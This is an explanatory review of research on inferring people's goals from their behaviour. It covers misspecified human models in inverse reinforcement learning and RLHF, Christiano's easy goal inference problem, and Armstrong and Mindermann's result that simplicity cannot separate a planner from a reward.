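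The theorem assumes that the person acts optimally. The learner estimates the whole set of rewards that fit the person's behaviour, so ambiguity remains however small ε becomes. The learner must also estimate the transition function from its samples.

Even with a correct human model, a small sampling error can sometimes make the inferred reward badly wrong. Suppose rewards can depend only on the state, and a person picks an action because it leads to a good state slightly more often than the alternative does. If the action leads there slightly less often in the learner's sample, the only rewards that fit rank the bad state at least as high as the good one. Metelli and colleagues use a case like this to show that an arbitrarily small error in the transition function can abruptly change the set of fitting rewards.

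### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues built their simulated people from the *Bellman update*, a standard way to calculate how much each state is worth. The calculation starts from a guess and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best available average of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

V_{i+1}(s) = max_a Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V_i(s′)]

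Here P is the transition function, r the reward and γ the discount factor. After enough repetitions the values converge, and a rational person takes the action that gives the maximum. Chan and colleagues created eight biases, each by changing one part of the formula, and gave each bias a parameter that sets its strength.

| Part of the update | Bias | What the simulated person does |
|---|---|---|
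| Maximum over actions | Boltzmann noise | Takes better actions more often, but not always |
| Transition function | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Transition function | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward | Prospect bias | Responds less than proportionally to large gains and losses, and can weigh losses more heavily |
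| Sum of present and future | Extremal | Cares about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Low discount factor | Gives too little weight to later rewards |
| Discounting | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Is most impatient about short delays |

They tested these people in 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states each had a reward that could take four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The learner observed a trajectory of 3, 15 or 30 steps and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Its score was the *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that assigns all 64 candidates the same probability scores 4.16.

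In the first experiments, the learner knew the person's bias and its strength exactly. Every bias except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the person's behaviour revealed more about the reward than a rational person's did, once the learner had enough data. The advantage was largest with 30 steps, and a strongly optimistic person was the most informative. This comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference harder.

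A perfectly optimal person may act the same way under many different rewards, like the driver who always takes the motorway, while a Boltzmann-rational person's mistakes reveal more about their reward.

Chan and colleagues proved that the Boltzmann policy can identify the reward completely in cases where the rational policy gives no information about it. In their example, a person chooses between an action worth some positive whole number and an action worth nothing. But a learner knows the exact policy only with unlimited data. With β = 1, the person chooses the worthless action about once in 8,100 choices if the other is worth 9, and about once in 22,000 if it is worth 10, so it would take tens of thousands of choices to tell which value is right.

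The same effect appeared in a driving simulation. The driver's goal was to merge into the right lane, between two slower cars, while keeping up speed. The four candidate rewards differed in the weight they gave to speed. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, and the learner was given this number.

| Planning horizon | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 |
| 5 | 0.824 |
| 7 | 1.383 |

Giving all four rewards the same probability would score 1.386, so the learner got almost no information from the driver with the longest horizon. That driver merged between the two cars whatever its reward. Drivers with shorter horizons went off the road to overtake if their reward put enough weight on speed, which let the learner narrow down the four rewards.

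A second inference method gave similar results. The measure of accuracy was the cosine of the angle between the inferred and true reward weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The cosine was 0.999 at horizon 3, 0.940 at horizon 5 and 0.350 at horizon 7, even though the method began its search at the true weights. A car using the inferred reward drove better at horizon 5 (0.981 out of 1) than at horizon 3 (0.939), although the horizon 3 reward was more accurate.

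### What happens when the learner assumes the wrong bias

In the next set of experiments, the learner assumed that everyone was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, whatever their actual bias. Its log loss rose so much that in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. This increase was much larger than any difference in loss between biases when the learner knew which bias the person had. Chan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who plans only a few steps ahead and so walks to a nearby reward without considering a distant one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

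A rough model of the bias was often good enough. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually did much better than the Boltzmann learner. So did learners that modelled a short planning horizon as a low discount factor, or vice versa. This is encouraging for methods such as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), which learn how people behave from data and are unlikely to get it exactly right.

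The Boltzmann learner may have done poorly partly because it was overconfident, since β stayed at 10 however erratically the person behaved. In simulations and a user study, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that assuming too high a β could make the inferred reward much less accurate. Fitting β to the data helped, even when people had systematic biases. A lower β doesn't correct those biases, but it gives each choice less weight, so a learner with a wrong model stays closer to its prior.

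Chan and colleagues do not show how the harm from a wrong model compares with the harm from having less data. They report how trajectory length affects learners that know the bias, but do not give the trajectory length used to compare right and wrong models. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a learner with the right model and a 3-step trajectory does better than one with the wrong model and a 30-step trajectory.

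Log loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so more data can make a wrong model look worse. Suppose the learner in the now-or-later example considers only two values of x, 4 and 0.69, and initially gives each a probability of 50%. With the right discount factor, it gives the true value a probability of about 55% after 10 typical choices and about 87% after 100. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9 instead, that probability falls to about 0.1% after 10 choices, and its average log loss is worse than the prior's after just one. By this measure, the wrong model does more harm than scarce data at every sample size.

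### Mistakes about the person's options

A learner can also go wrong by misjudging which options a person was choosing among, as with the driver who had never heard of the motorway. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) sorted such mistakes into five kinds in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. The learner knew how much the goal was worth, but had to infer how the person felt about lava and about taking longer. It saw one demonstration, the best route among the person's options. They then compared it with a learner that saw the same demonstration and knew the person's options. The table gives the average regret over 24 trials for each kind of mistake. In the table, "the best route" means the best one in either the person's options or the learner's assumed options.

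| Was the best route open to the person? | Options the learner assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | All of the person's options and others | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some of the person's options and others | −0.001 |
| No | All of the person's options and others | 0.228 |
| No | Some of the person's options and others | 2.059 |

Negative regret means that the mistake happened to help. The median was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change the learner's performance. A few cases with very high regret, up to 24.7, account for the large average in the last row. These can happen when all of the person's options are bad. The person picks the least bad route, but the learner infers that every alternative was better, and therefore that the person wants a long route with a lot of lava.

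The first two averages cancel out because the situations mirror each other. If the person would choose the same route from either set of options, swapping the learner's set with the person's reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its mirror image. This result gives little reassurance about a learner that always errs in the same direction.

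They also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The learner wrongly thought that the person had rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and the regret was 0.666. Since the results were worst when the learner left out some of the person's real options, the researchers suggest assuming a large set of options.

Every learner in these experiments saw only one demonstration, so a wrong assumption about human behaviour can do serious harm even when data are as scarce as possible. Repeating the demonstration wouldn't correct the assumption, because a person given the same options would choose the same route again.

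### Is the person teaching or just acting?

People may also behave differently when they know that a robot is learning from them. Suppose a person can reach their destination by the pavement or across the grass, and both are allowed. Someone who just wants to get there might take either, but someone who wants to show the robot that grass is allowed will walk on it. So if the person takes the pavement, a robot that assumes it is being taught will be much more confident that grass is forbidden.

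Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that mistaking a teacher for someone who is just acting is never worse than mistaking someone who is just acting for a teacher. The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome. It compares both mistakes with the case where the person is just acting and the robot expects this. If the person instead tries to teach that robot, the result can't be worse, as long as the teaching works at least as well as just acting did. If the robot instead expects teaching, the result can't be better, because the robot was already making the best use of the person's behaviour.

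The test used existing data from 60 people, who earned two cents a point for moving through a grid. The goal was worth 10 points, and each of three tile colours either was safe or deducted 2 points, so there were 8 possible reward functions. One group earned points only for their own moves. The other group knew that someone else would learn from their demonstration and that the learner's points would be added to their own.

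The robot that expected ordinary behaviour inferred the reward more accurately with both groups, although the difference for the teachers was not statistically significant. This was surprising because the theorem implies that a robot with a correct model of teachers should do at least as well with them. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%. That would still have been higher than the other robot's accuracy, so real teachers must have differed from the model in other ways too.

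Giving the robot a mixture of the two models improved its predictions of what people did, but not its inferences about the reward. Milli and Dragan show how a model that predicts behaviour better can even lead to worse inferences about the reward. Suppose three people want A and six want B. Of those who want A, two produce behaviour x and one produces y. Of those who want B, two produce y and four produce z. A model that matches these frequencies gives y a probability of 1/3 under either reward, so if A and B have equal prior probabilities, they remain equally likely after y is observed. A less accurate model gives y a probability of 2/3 under B. Observing y then makes B more likely than A, which is correct for two of the three people who produce y.

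The less accurate model gives better inferences here only because the prior is wrong. B is twice as common as A, and the model's error offsets the prior's. With the correct prior, the model that matches the frequencies would also give better inferences.

### Varying both errors with real people

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) collected choices from real people in a game with a known reward, and varied both the human model and the amount of data. Fifty people learned a delivery game in which they earned money for reaching a destination and lost money for each move. They then compared pairs of three-step clips from the game, making 1,812 choices in total.

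The researchers learned rewards from these choices with two human models. The reward-sum model, then standard, assumes people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. The decision-quality model, which the paper calls the regret model, assumes they prefer the clip whose moves are closer to the best possible ones. The models give different answers, for example, for a clip of a car speeding towards a wall that ends just before the crash, because the total reward is high but the driving is terrible. The decision-quality model predicted people's choices somewhat better. Its average log loss was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the reward-sum model and 0.69 for giving each clip a 50% chance.

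With training sets of about 181 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal play, meaning a score above 0.9 on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. With about 18 to 90 choices, the decision-quality model reached that level more often than the less accurate model. More data could therefore make up for the less accurate model's errors. When the researchers used the learned rewards on 100 other maps, they found no significant difference between the models.

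This is the opposite of the now-or-later example, in which more data makes the wrong model's decisions worse. The difference is that the reward-sum model's limit reward seems to have been good enough for this game. When the limit reward is good enough, a wrong model mainly slows learning.

The worst failure in the study had another cause. From the first 1,437 choices the researchers collected, the reward-sum model learned a reward that scored −12.7, while the decision-quality model scored 0.999 with the same data. The two clips in each comparison always had the same number of moves before any ending, so adding the same amount to the reward for every move raised both totals equally. Under the reward-sum model, the choices therefore gave no information about whether moving was good or bad. If the learned reward for every move is positive, the best plan is never to finish the delivery.

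The researchers then added 375 choices, including some with clips that ended early, and the problem disappeared. Removing only the choices with early endings brought back the score of −12.7. The reward-sum model did far better with a tenth of the full data set, about 181 choices, than with 1,437 choices without early endings.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people choose instead of changing the learner's model. They randomly assigned players of a similar game to groups and encouraged some groups to choose the way one of the two models assumes people do. In one experiment, 39 people saw the total reward of each clip, 43 saw how far its moves fell short of the best ones, and 42 saw neither. Both kinds of information made people's choices fit the corresponding model significantly better. The rewards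 learned from those choices also led to near-optimal play more often. For the reward-sum model, this advantage held for every size of training set except the largest, where the control group caught up.

Showing people these figures requires knowing the true reward, so it isn't a practical way to find out what someone wants. A more practical method was to change the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decisions. With 9 people in each group, the new wording had only a small effect on their choices, but it too produced better rewards. The researchers judged the improvement in rewards from their graphs, without a significance test.

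Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained groups of 10 people, with each group learning to follow one of the models. Training in the decision-quality model made people's choices fit that model better and improved the rewards learned from them. Training in the reward-sum model made people's choices fit that model much better, but the rewards learned from them were worse than those learned from the control group. The researchers attribute this to the reward-sum model's ambiguity.

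## Why would unlimited data on a person's behaviour not reveal their goals?

Researchers who simulate people choose the biases themselves, so they know what a correct human model would look like. Nobody has such a model of a real person, and it isn't obvious that more observation would supply one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered a learner with unlimited data on a person's behaviour. He concluded that inferring what the person wants would still be an open problem, because someone has to specify which of the person's actions were mistakes.

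### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano questions a plan to observe what a user says and does, infer their preferences, and try to make the world better according to those preferences. The plan assumes that a person is an imperfect rational agent whose real values we can extract from their imperfect attempts to pursue them. To isolate this assumption, Christiano supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what they would do after any sequence of observations. The learner then has to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem.

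For our commuter, the table would cover every traffic pattern, every radio report and cities the driver has never visited, as well as the driver's answer to any question about motorways. This would eliminate finite-data error and the ambiguity that comes from watching someone in too few environments. Our answer about the driver's goals also doesn't have to be exact or take the form of a reward function.

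Such a table would clear up many ordinary misunderstandings. If the driver avoids the motorway, we can look up what they would do after studying a year of traffic records. If they would switch to the motorway, they were probably misinformed about jams. If they would stay in the side streets, they may dislike motorways, distrust the records or be too set in their habits to act on them. We can also look up what they would say if we asked them why. But people sometimes misdescribe their own motives, so deciding how far to believe the answer requires another assumption about how the person works.

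### Why better prediction leads only to mimicry

The table already predicts the person perfectly, so developers can't improve it in the usual way, by making its predictions more accurate. A program that follows the table does exactly what the person would do, including their mistakes.

To do better than the person, a program must depart from the table somewhere, and it needs a reason to choose where. In the now-or-later example, a helpful program should pick "later" if the person's impatience is a mistake and "now" if it is a real preference. Both accounts explain the choices with the same discount factor, so they give the same table entry at every delay. They differ only in whether they treat the impatience as a mistake, and a later theorem shows that behaviour alone can't settle such differences.

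The error model therefore determines what the program should keep from the person's behaviour and what it should discard, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Most IRL research treats it more like an afterthought, for example by assuming random noise in the observations or random choices that lean towards better actions. Christiano objects that evolution produced a complicated mess of interacting processes, not a rational agent with some noise added. The most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, which we do not want a program to pursue for us.

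He doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of their goals would be any easier than describing human behaviour in full. It is harder in one respect, because a developer can train a model of behaviour by checking its predictions against recorded actions, but the recordings don't label which actions were mistakes. We could ask people to supply the labels, but then we would need to know when they are right about their own mistakes.

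### When matching a person is enough

These problems don't matter for a program that only has to perform as well as an expert, and Christiano calls IRL a powerful approach for that purpose. He also accepts that it can do more than that in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that the same methods would work for designing a city, running a company or setting policy, because the consequences of those decisions aren't confined to a simple domain.

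Even a simple error model can let a program do better than the person it learns from. For example, a Boltzmann learner can leave out a driver's random slips. But such a model can't help someone who makes the same mistake every morning.

Christiano later partly defended modest aims in *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*. A narrow learner works out, for example, that someone wants to arrange an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or to fix a bug without introducing new ones. It corrects only the errors that the person would recognise as such. An ambitious learner works out what the person wants in the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died. Christiano argues that the narrow approach could achieve more than it seems, because people have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding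 better what they want. A program could pursue these goals with great ingenuity without having to settle questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

But intermediate goals can stop being useful when circumstances change. People want dollars for what they buy, yet a program that has learned only that its owner wants dollars may keep collecting them after the currency collapses, unless it detects that it should check with its owner. Christiano is not sure that narrow learning would be enough in the long run, since machines may eventually make far better plans than humans can, and people will want to use them. So his argument applies to the more ambitious uses of reward learning, in which a program has to improve on human decisions that nobody knows how to correct.

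### Is there a fact about what the person wants?

Cognitive science might supply a good error model, but Christiano thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined. We can easily describe a person who has no single reward function. Their behaviour might come from several processes with different aims. Their preferences might change over time or depend on which options are on offer. They might wish they had different preferences, and how they settle that conflict might depend on what they thought about first.

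*Ambitious vs narrow value learning* discusses everyday questions, such as how to balance our own welfare against other people's, or whether to do what we enjoy in the moment or what we really want to pursue. For many of these, Christiano thinks a unified notion of "what I want" is unlikely to exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and challenges aligning AI with preferences at all. It argues that preferences fail to capture much of the meaning of human values, and that a utility function can't represent values that can't be compared on a common scale.

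Defenders of goal inference reply that calling a behaviour a "bias" presupposes a difference between what people do and what they should have done by their own standards. Someone who notices their own bias usually thinks "that was stupid" rather than "I don't know what I want". It would also be hard to explain what makes any choice right or wrong if people had no real values to fall short of.

This is a fair point about clear mistakes, but it doesn't show that the person making them has a complete reward function. A committee can make a decision that every member thinks is stupid, even if the members want different things and the committee has no settled goal. A person could be similar. The easy goal inference problem asks only for a reasonable approximation, so an answer could cover the clear cases and leave the others open. Such an answer would be least useful for the contested decisions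 where Christiano most wants guidance.

A different worry is that some desires never affect behaviour. Suppose a person has two desires, but something in their brain stops one of them from influencing anything they do or say. Someone without that desire could have exactly the same table, so even a perfect error model applied to the table would miss it. A learner would have to look inside the brain to find it. It is debatable, however, whether a desire that would never affect what a person does or says should count as one of their goals.

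### What people's guesses about one another show

People work out what others want all the time from far less than a complete policy, and they do much better than chance, so they must be using assumptions about human error that work reasonably well. This is good evidence that goal inference is possible in familiar situations, where most guesses are about people much like the guesser, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar situations. People also get feedback mainly on their predictions of behaviour, so someone who is wrong about why a friend smokes may never find out.

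Researchers who mistook one of an alien species' habits for one of its values could go on predicting the aliens correctly, whereas a physicist with a wrong theory eventually makes a wrong prediction. This difference casts doubt on the comparison with physics in one optimistic argument about learning values. The argument is that thousands of researchers who studied a cooperative alien species for many generations would surely come to understand what the aliens valued, and that if people can do this, it should be possible to specify the method and automate it, much as we might automate the discovery of physical laws.

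Language models have picked up much of this human common sense. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying about a decade earlier that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards because it wouldn't know that anyone cared about it. By 2024, Google's Gemini could tell that someone probably cared about it. Dragan's worry by then was that developers had no reliable way to make this knowledge the target that a system is trained to pursue. Asking the model was promising but unreliable. One test asked whether to make people merely think they were happy if really improving their lives was too costly. The model answered no when it also had to explain its answer, but otherwise answered yes.

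### Other ways to get from behaviour to goals

We could model people as agents with limited computing power instead of as rational agents with noise. Suppose someone will lose a foot unless they correctly say whether a distant digit of pi is even, and they get it wrong. A learner that assumes perfect optimality infers that they wanted to lose the foot. If it allows for limited computing power, it infers that the question was too hard, and it can learn how they feel about their feet from an easier decision, such as whether to shoot their own foot.

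With the complete table, such a learner would consider every pair of a reward R and a bounded method of pursuing it, f. It would keep the pairs that reproduce the table and weight them by their prior probability:

P(R, f | table) ∝ P(R) × P(f), for every pair with f(R) = table

Behavioural data can only rule out pairs of goals and decision methods. Among the remaining pairs, the prior alone determines which is more likely, so modelling human mistakes becomes a matter of choosing a prior over bounded decision methods. It is sensible to include limits on computing power in that prior, but they explain why someone gets a digit of pi wrong much better than they explain why someone smokes.

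A more promising approach is to look at the table entries that give the choices a person would make after learning the relevant facts and thinking for a year. If people choose better with more information and time, a learner could extrapolate this trend without a list of human errors. Steinhardt and Evans discuss this idea and point out that prediction would then be enough, if the learner predicted what people would choose on reflection rather than what they would do today.

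It is difficult to decide which reflection counts, because the table also contains the choices a person would make after a year with a skilled propagandist. Even honest reflection could go wrong. For example, someone able to alter their own mind might make themselves certain of their religion before thinking any further. They might then never reconsider, although with an unaltered mind they would eventually have decided against such certainty. We would therefore still need a model of error, but it would only have to cover mistakes in deliberation, not every kind of mistake people make.

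Christiano prefers to define values through deliberation. He set out an early version of this approach in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). ("Indirect normativity" means specifying a process for working out a goal instead of stating the goal.) He did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI, but thought it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, he suggests that an outcome is valuable to the extent that the person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. A program could support this deliberation by correcting errors that frustrate the person's immediate aims, without knowing what the person will eventually conclude.

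*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) includes a later proposal of this kind. A person today may be unable to judge the far future, but can judge whom they would trust to think about it, such as a somewhat wiser version of themselves. That version then chooses a successor, and eventually someone in the chain understands enough to judge. The result depends on the early choices, so a person who is bad at recognising wisdom could send the chain in the wrong direction.

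*How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of the same research, describes a less ambitious role for AI. (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, whose approach the 2021 report presents, and ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge.) The AI would give people the time, space and safety to work out for themselves what they want, and keep their options open in the meantime. This avoids most of the easy goal inference problem, but the AI would still have to recognise which actions closed off options that people might later want.

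A learner could also infer only the values that matter for avoiding catastrophe. It might be unable to infer whether someone would like a new city to resemble New York or Jakarta, but could still infer that they would not want to lose control of their government. A fairly short description of human limitations might be enough. The learner would have to detect a loss of control in situations unlike any in its data, and it could not design the city better than people can. That may be acceptable to someone whose main concern is safety.

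### Misjudged actions, information and plans

Real learners know far less than a person's complete policy. Steinhardt and Evans (2017) describe three things that a learner can misjudge about a person in practice.

A learner has to make assumptions about what the person did or could have done. If it wrongly treats an action as available, it may infer that the person badly wanted to avoid that action. Even recognising an action can involve an assumption about values. Suppose a video shows someone attacking a pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the learner's software labels the blow a choice, the learner will treat it as evidence of what the pilot wants. The learner can't check that label against the video, because the video doesn't show what went on in the pilot's mind.

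A learner can also misjudge what people know. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. If someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work, they may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong bottle or want the side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. A learner that doesn't account for forgetting may also infer that a person who keeps resetting forgotten passwords enjoys doing so.

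The goals of long-term plans are hard to infer because the data leaves out much of what the plans are for. Internet companies have many short records of many people, but few complete records of one person's life. A student's browsing history may show months of reading course notes but not the exam or the job that followed. A reward-learning system may then infer that the student likes reading course notes for its own sake.

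A complete policy would help with several of these cases. We could look up whether the walker would still set out after hearing that the café was closed, and what the student would do with the evenings once the exam was over. But the policy would not reveal whether the pilot's reflex reflected something the pilot valued.

A learner can quickly become confident in the wrong answer when a person procrastinates. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A rational person would do the task at once or not at all, since waiting gains nothing. After six days, a learner that assumed Alice was rational apart from random noise was therefore very confident that the task was worth less to her than the effort.

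But Alice may care a great deal. Suppose the work is worth −1 to her, the reward is worth 4 and arrives two days after the work, and she divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *d*, a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. Working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 4/4 = 0.5, so she waits. The next day she faces the same comparison and waits again. On the last day the alternative is never to do the task, which is worth 0, so she works.

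A second learner in the simulation allowed for this kind of discounting and never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring. When Alice finally did the work, the first learner attributed all nine days to random behaviour and returned roughly to its initial estimate of the reward, so it learned almost nothing from them.

### Why accurate predictions don't validate the inferred goal

The first learner predicted that Alice would keep waiting, which was correct for most of the nine days. Steinhardt and Evans give a more extreme example, in which a person does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but it may lose that advantage through a small mistake elsewhere.

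A small mistake in the second model can make it score worse than the first on log loss, the measure used in the experiments with simulated biases. Suppose the first model gives the boring task a probability of 99% every day. Its total loss over the 100 days is about 5.6, most of it from the last day. Suppose the second model predicts the last day perfectly but gives the person a 10% chance of taking each earlier day off, when in fact they never do. Its loss is about 10.4, so a developer who compared the models' predictions would keep the one with the wrong goal. For the second model to have the lower loss, it must give each day's work a probability above about 94.5%. If the goal took 1,000 days and the first model gave the boring task a probability of 99.9% every day, the threshold would rise to about 99.2%.

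One might object that people pursue goals in distinctive ways, so a model that includes the goal could better predict the details of their behaviour. A student who wants to pass an exam, for instance, concentrates on the topics likely to come up. Steinhardt and Evans consider this reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent in language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, yet models built on trees had predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a sequence. The trees mattered mostly in rare sentences, which had little effect on the overall score.

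The wrong goal will produce wrong predictions if circumstances change enough. If the person were offered a shortcut to the goal on day 50, they would take it, but the first model would predict that they carry on with the boring task. In *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, Steinhardt describes a model that infers how much shoppers like various drinks from what they buy, without knowing the weather. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, so the model may attribute the preference to something else that happens to vary with temperature, or conclude that shoppers hardly care which drink they get. It may still predict sales well, even if the variable it labels "utility" doesn't match what the shoppers want. Steinhardt therefore proposes trusting an inferred quantity only if it leads to good predictions in many different situations, including hypothetical ones. The model would then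 have to be right about any part of a person's utility function that would affect their actions in at least one of those situations.

Christiano's lookup table covers a person's behaviour in every situation, but Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which even that much data would not reveal the person's values. Bob is a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he denies the health risks or believes he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of situations. But most people would not want an assistant to offer Bob cigarettes at random moments, because their experience of addiction suggests that he smokes without valuing it. Steinhardt and Evans see no easy way to turn this kind of insight into a formal assumption, and they conclude that standard IRL would miss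 Bob's true values even with data from infinitely many hypothetical situations.

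## When is a wrong human model itself a problem of ambiguity?

Bob's smoking has at least two explanations: he values it, or he smokes without valuing it. If he doesn't value it, a learner that considers only the first explanation has a wrong human model, while one that considers both has the right model among its candidates but can't tell which it is, because Bob behaves the same way in either case. Whether the problem is misspecification or ambiguity therefore depends on what the learner assumes.

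The discount factor in the now-or-later example can cause either misspecification or ambiguity. The person picks "now" 62% of the time because they have a discount factor of 0.5, an immediate reward of 1 and a later reward, x, of 4. If the learner knows the discount factor but neither reward, the only problem is ambiguity about the rewards. If it knows the immediate reward but wrongly assumes a discount factor of 0.9, the human model is misspecified and the learner infers that x is 0.69. If it knows the immediate reward and leaves the discount factor γ open, every pair (γ, x) with γ³x = 0.5 fits equally well, including the true pair (0.5, 4), the earlier wrong answer (0.9, 0.69) and others such as (0.7, 1.46).

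Leaving the discount factor open shows how uncertain x is, even though it doesn't determine x. With 10,000 choices, the learner that assumed a discount factor of 0.9 assigned high probability to x being between 0.63 and 0.74. A learner that allows any discount factor from 0.5 to 1 would give a range of about 0.5 to 4. An assistant that plans with a discount factor of 0.9 should pick "later" if the person's own factor is below about 0.71 and "now" if it is above. The allowed range includes both cases, so a developer can see that the decision is still open.

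Choices at a second delay would resolve the ambiguity. With a one-step delay, the person picks "later" 73% of the time, which requires γx = 2, and only γ = 0.5 and x = 4 satisfy both equations. Choices by several people who share a reward but differ in patience can also reveal both unknowns, although *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* shows that simple extensions of an existing method may wrongly give them all the same discount factor. Economists face the same choice about what to assume. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) treat behaviour as a function of rewards, beliefs and the discount factor, and ask when researchers can infer these from behaviour. Researchers often assume they know the discount factor, because they can infer it only under further restrictions.

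### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

More varied observations can determine a single unknown number, but not the whole human model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for a learner given the person's full policy π, which specifies everything the person would do. They call the human model a *planner*, p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The learner has to find a planner and a reward such that p(R) = π.

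Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward. They prove it in one line by choosing the planner that returns π whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward, so a Bayesian learner has to rely on its prior over planners. They compare this to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what *is* the case implies what *ought* to be.

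An assistant in this position can't guarantee a small loss either. Whatever policy it follows, there is a possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward. Everitt and colleagues showed this in earlier work on corrupted reward signals. The argument compares a reward with its negative. With a discount factor of 0.9, "later" is better than "now" by 1.92 under the rewards (1, 4) and worse by 1.92 under (−1, −4). If the assistant picks "later" with probability q, it loses 1.92(1 − q) on average in the first case and 1.92q in the second. These losses add up to 1.92, so at least one of them is 0.96 or more. Applying the same argument to the reward with the largest gap between its best and worst policies proves the general result.

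### Five explanations of the same choices

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing. In the first, the person has no goals and just follows the policy. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants only to do what the policy prescribes. In the third, the person wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, but always picks the worst available action. A fourth rival reverses both parts of the true explanation, so the person has the opposite goals and pursues them backwards.

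Their proofs concern people who always act the same way in a given state, but they note that the setting also covers behaviour that only looks random. So we can imagine that the person who picks "now" 62% of the time consults a hidden number from 1 to 100 and picks "now" whenever it is 62 or less. The table gives the true explanation and its four rivals.

| What the person wants | How they act on it | What an assistant pursuing that goal does |
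|---|---|---|
| 1 for "now", 4 for "later" | Discounts by 0.5 a step and usually picks what seems better | Picks "later" |
| −1 for "now", −4 for "later" | Discounts by 0.5 a step and usually picks what seems worse | Picks "now" |
| Nothing | Follows the hidden number regardless | Picks either |
| 1 for following the hidden number | Always picks the best option | Copies the person |
| −1 for following the hidden number | Always picks the worst option | Does the opposite of what the person would do |

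All five predict the same behaviour, and we can extend them all to any other delay, though the last three need a different cut-off for the hidden number. This makes the ambiguity worse than ordinary ambiguity about the reward, which a learner can often reduce by watching the person in other environments.

Most of these explanations are implausible, but some are plausible. For example, the person's impatience may be a real preference. This explanation pairs a planner that doesn't discount with a reward of 4 × 0.5^d for an outcome d steps away.

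Another ordinary rival explanation is standard in economics. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat people as rational and attribute the apparent randomness of their choices to factors the researcher can't observe, such as a passing need for cash. If these factors follow a particular bell-shaped distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Boltzmann formula. The person in our example, who chooses "later" 38% of the time, may therefore be making a mistake each time or may have a good reason each time. If an assistant always picks "now" for them, then measured by their own discounting, they gain an average of 0.19 per choice if they were making mistakes, but lose an average of 0.47 if they had good reasons.

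### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude the rivals

Scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit the person's policy. Adding a short instruction, "apply this planner to this reward", turns the program for the pair into a program for the policy.
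2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three degenerate pairs. For example, the program can attach a reward of zero to a planner that always returns the policy.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair of all.

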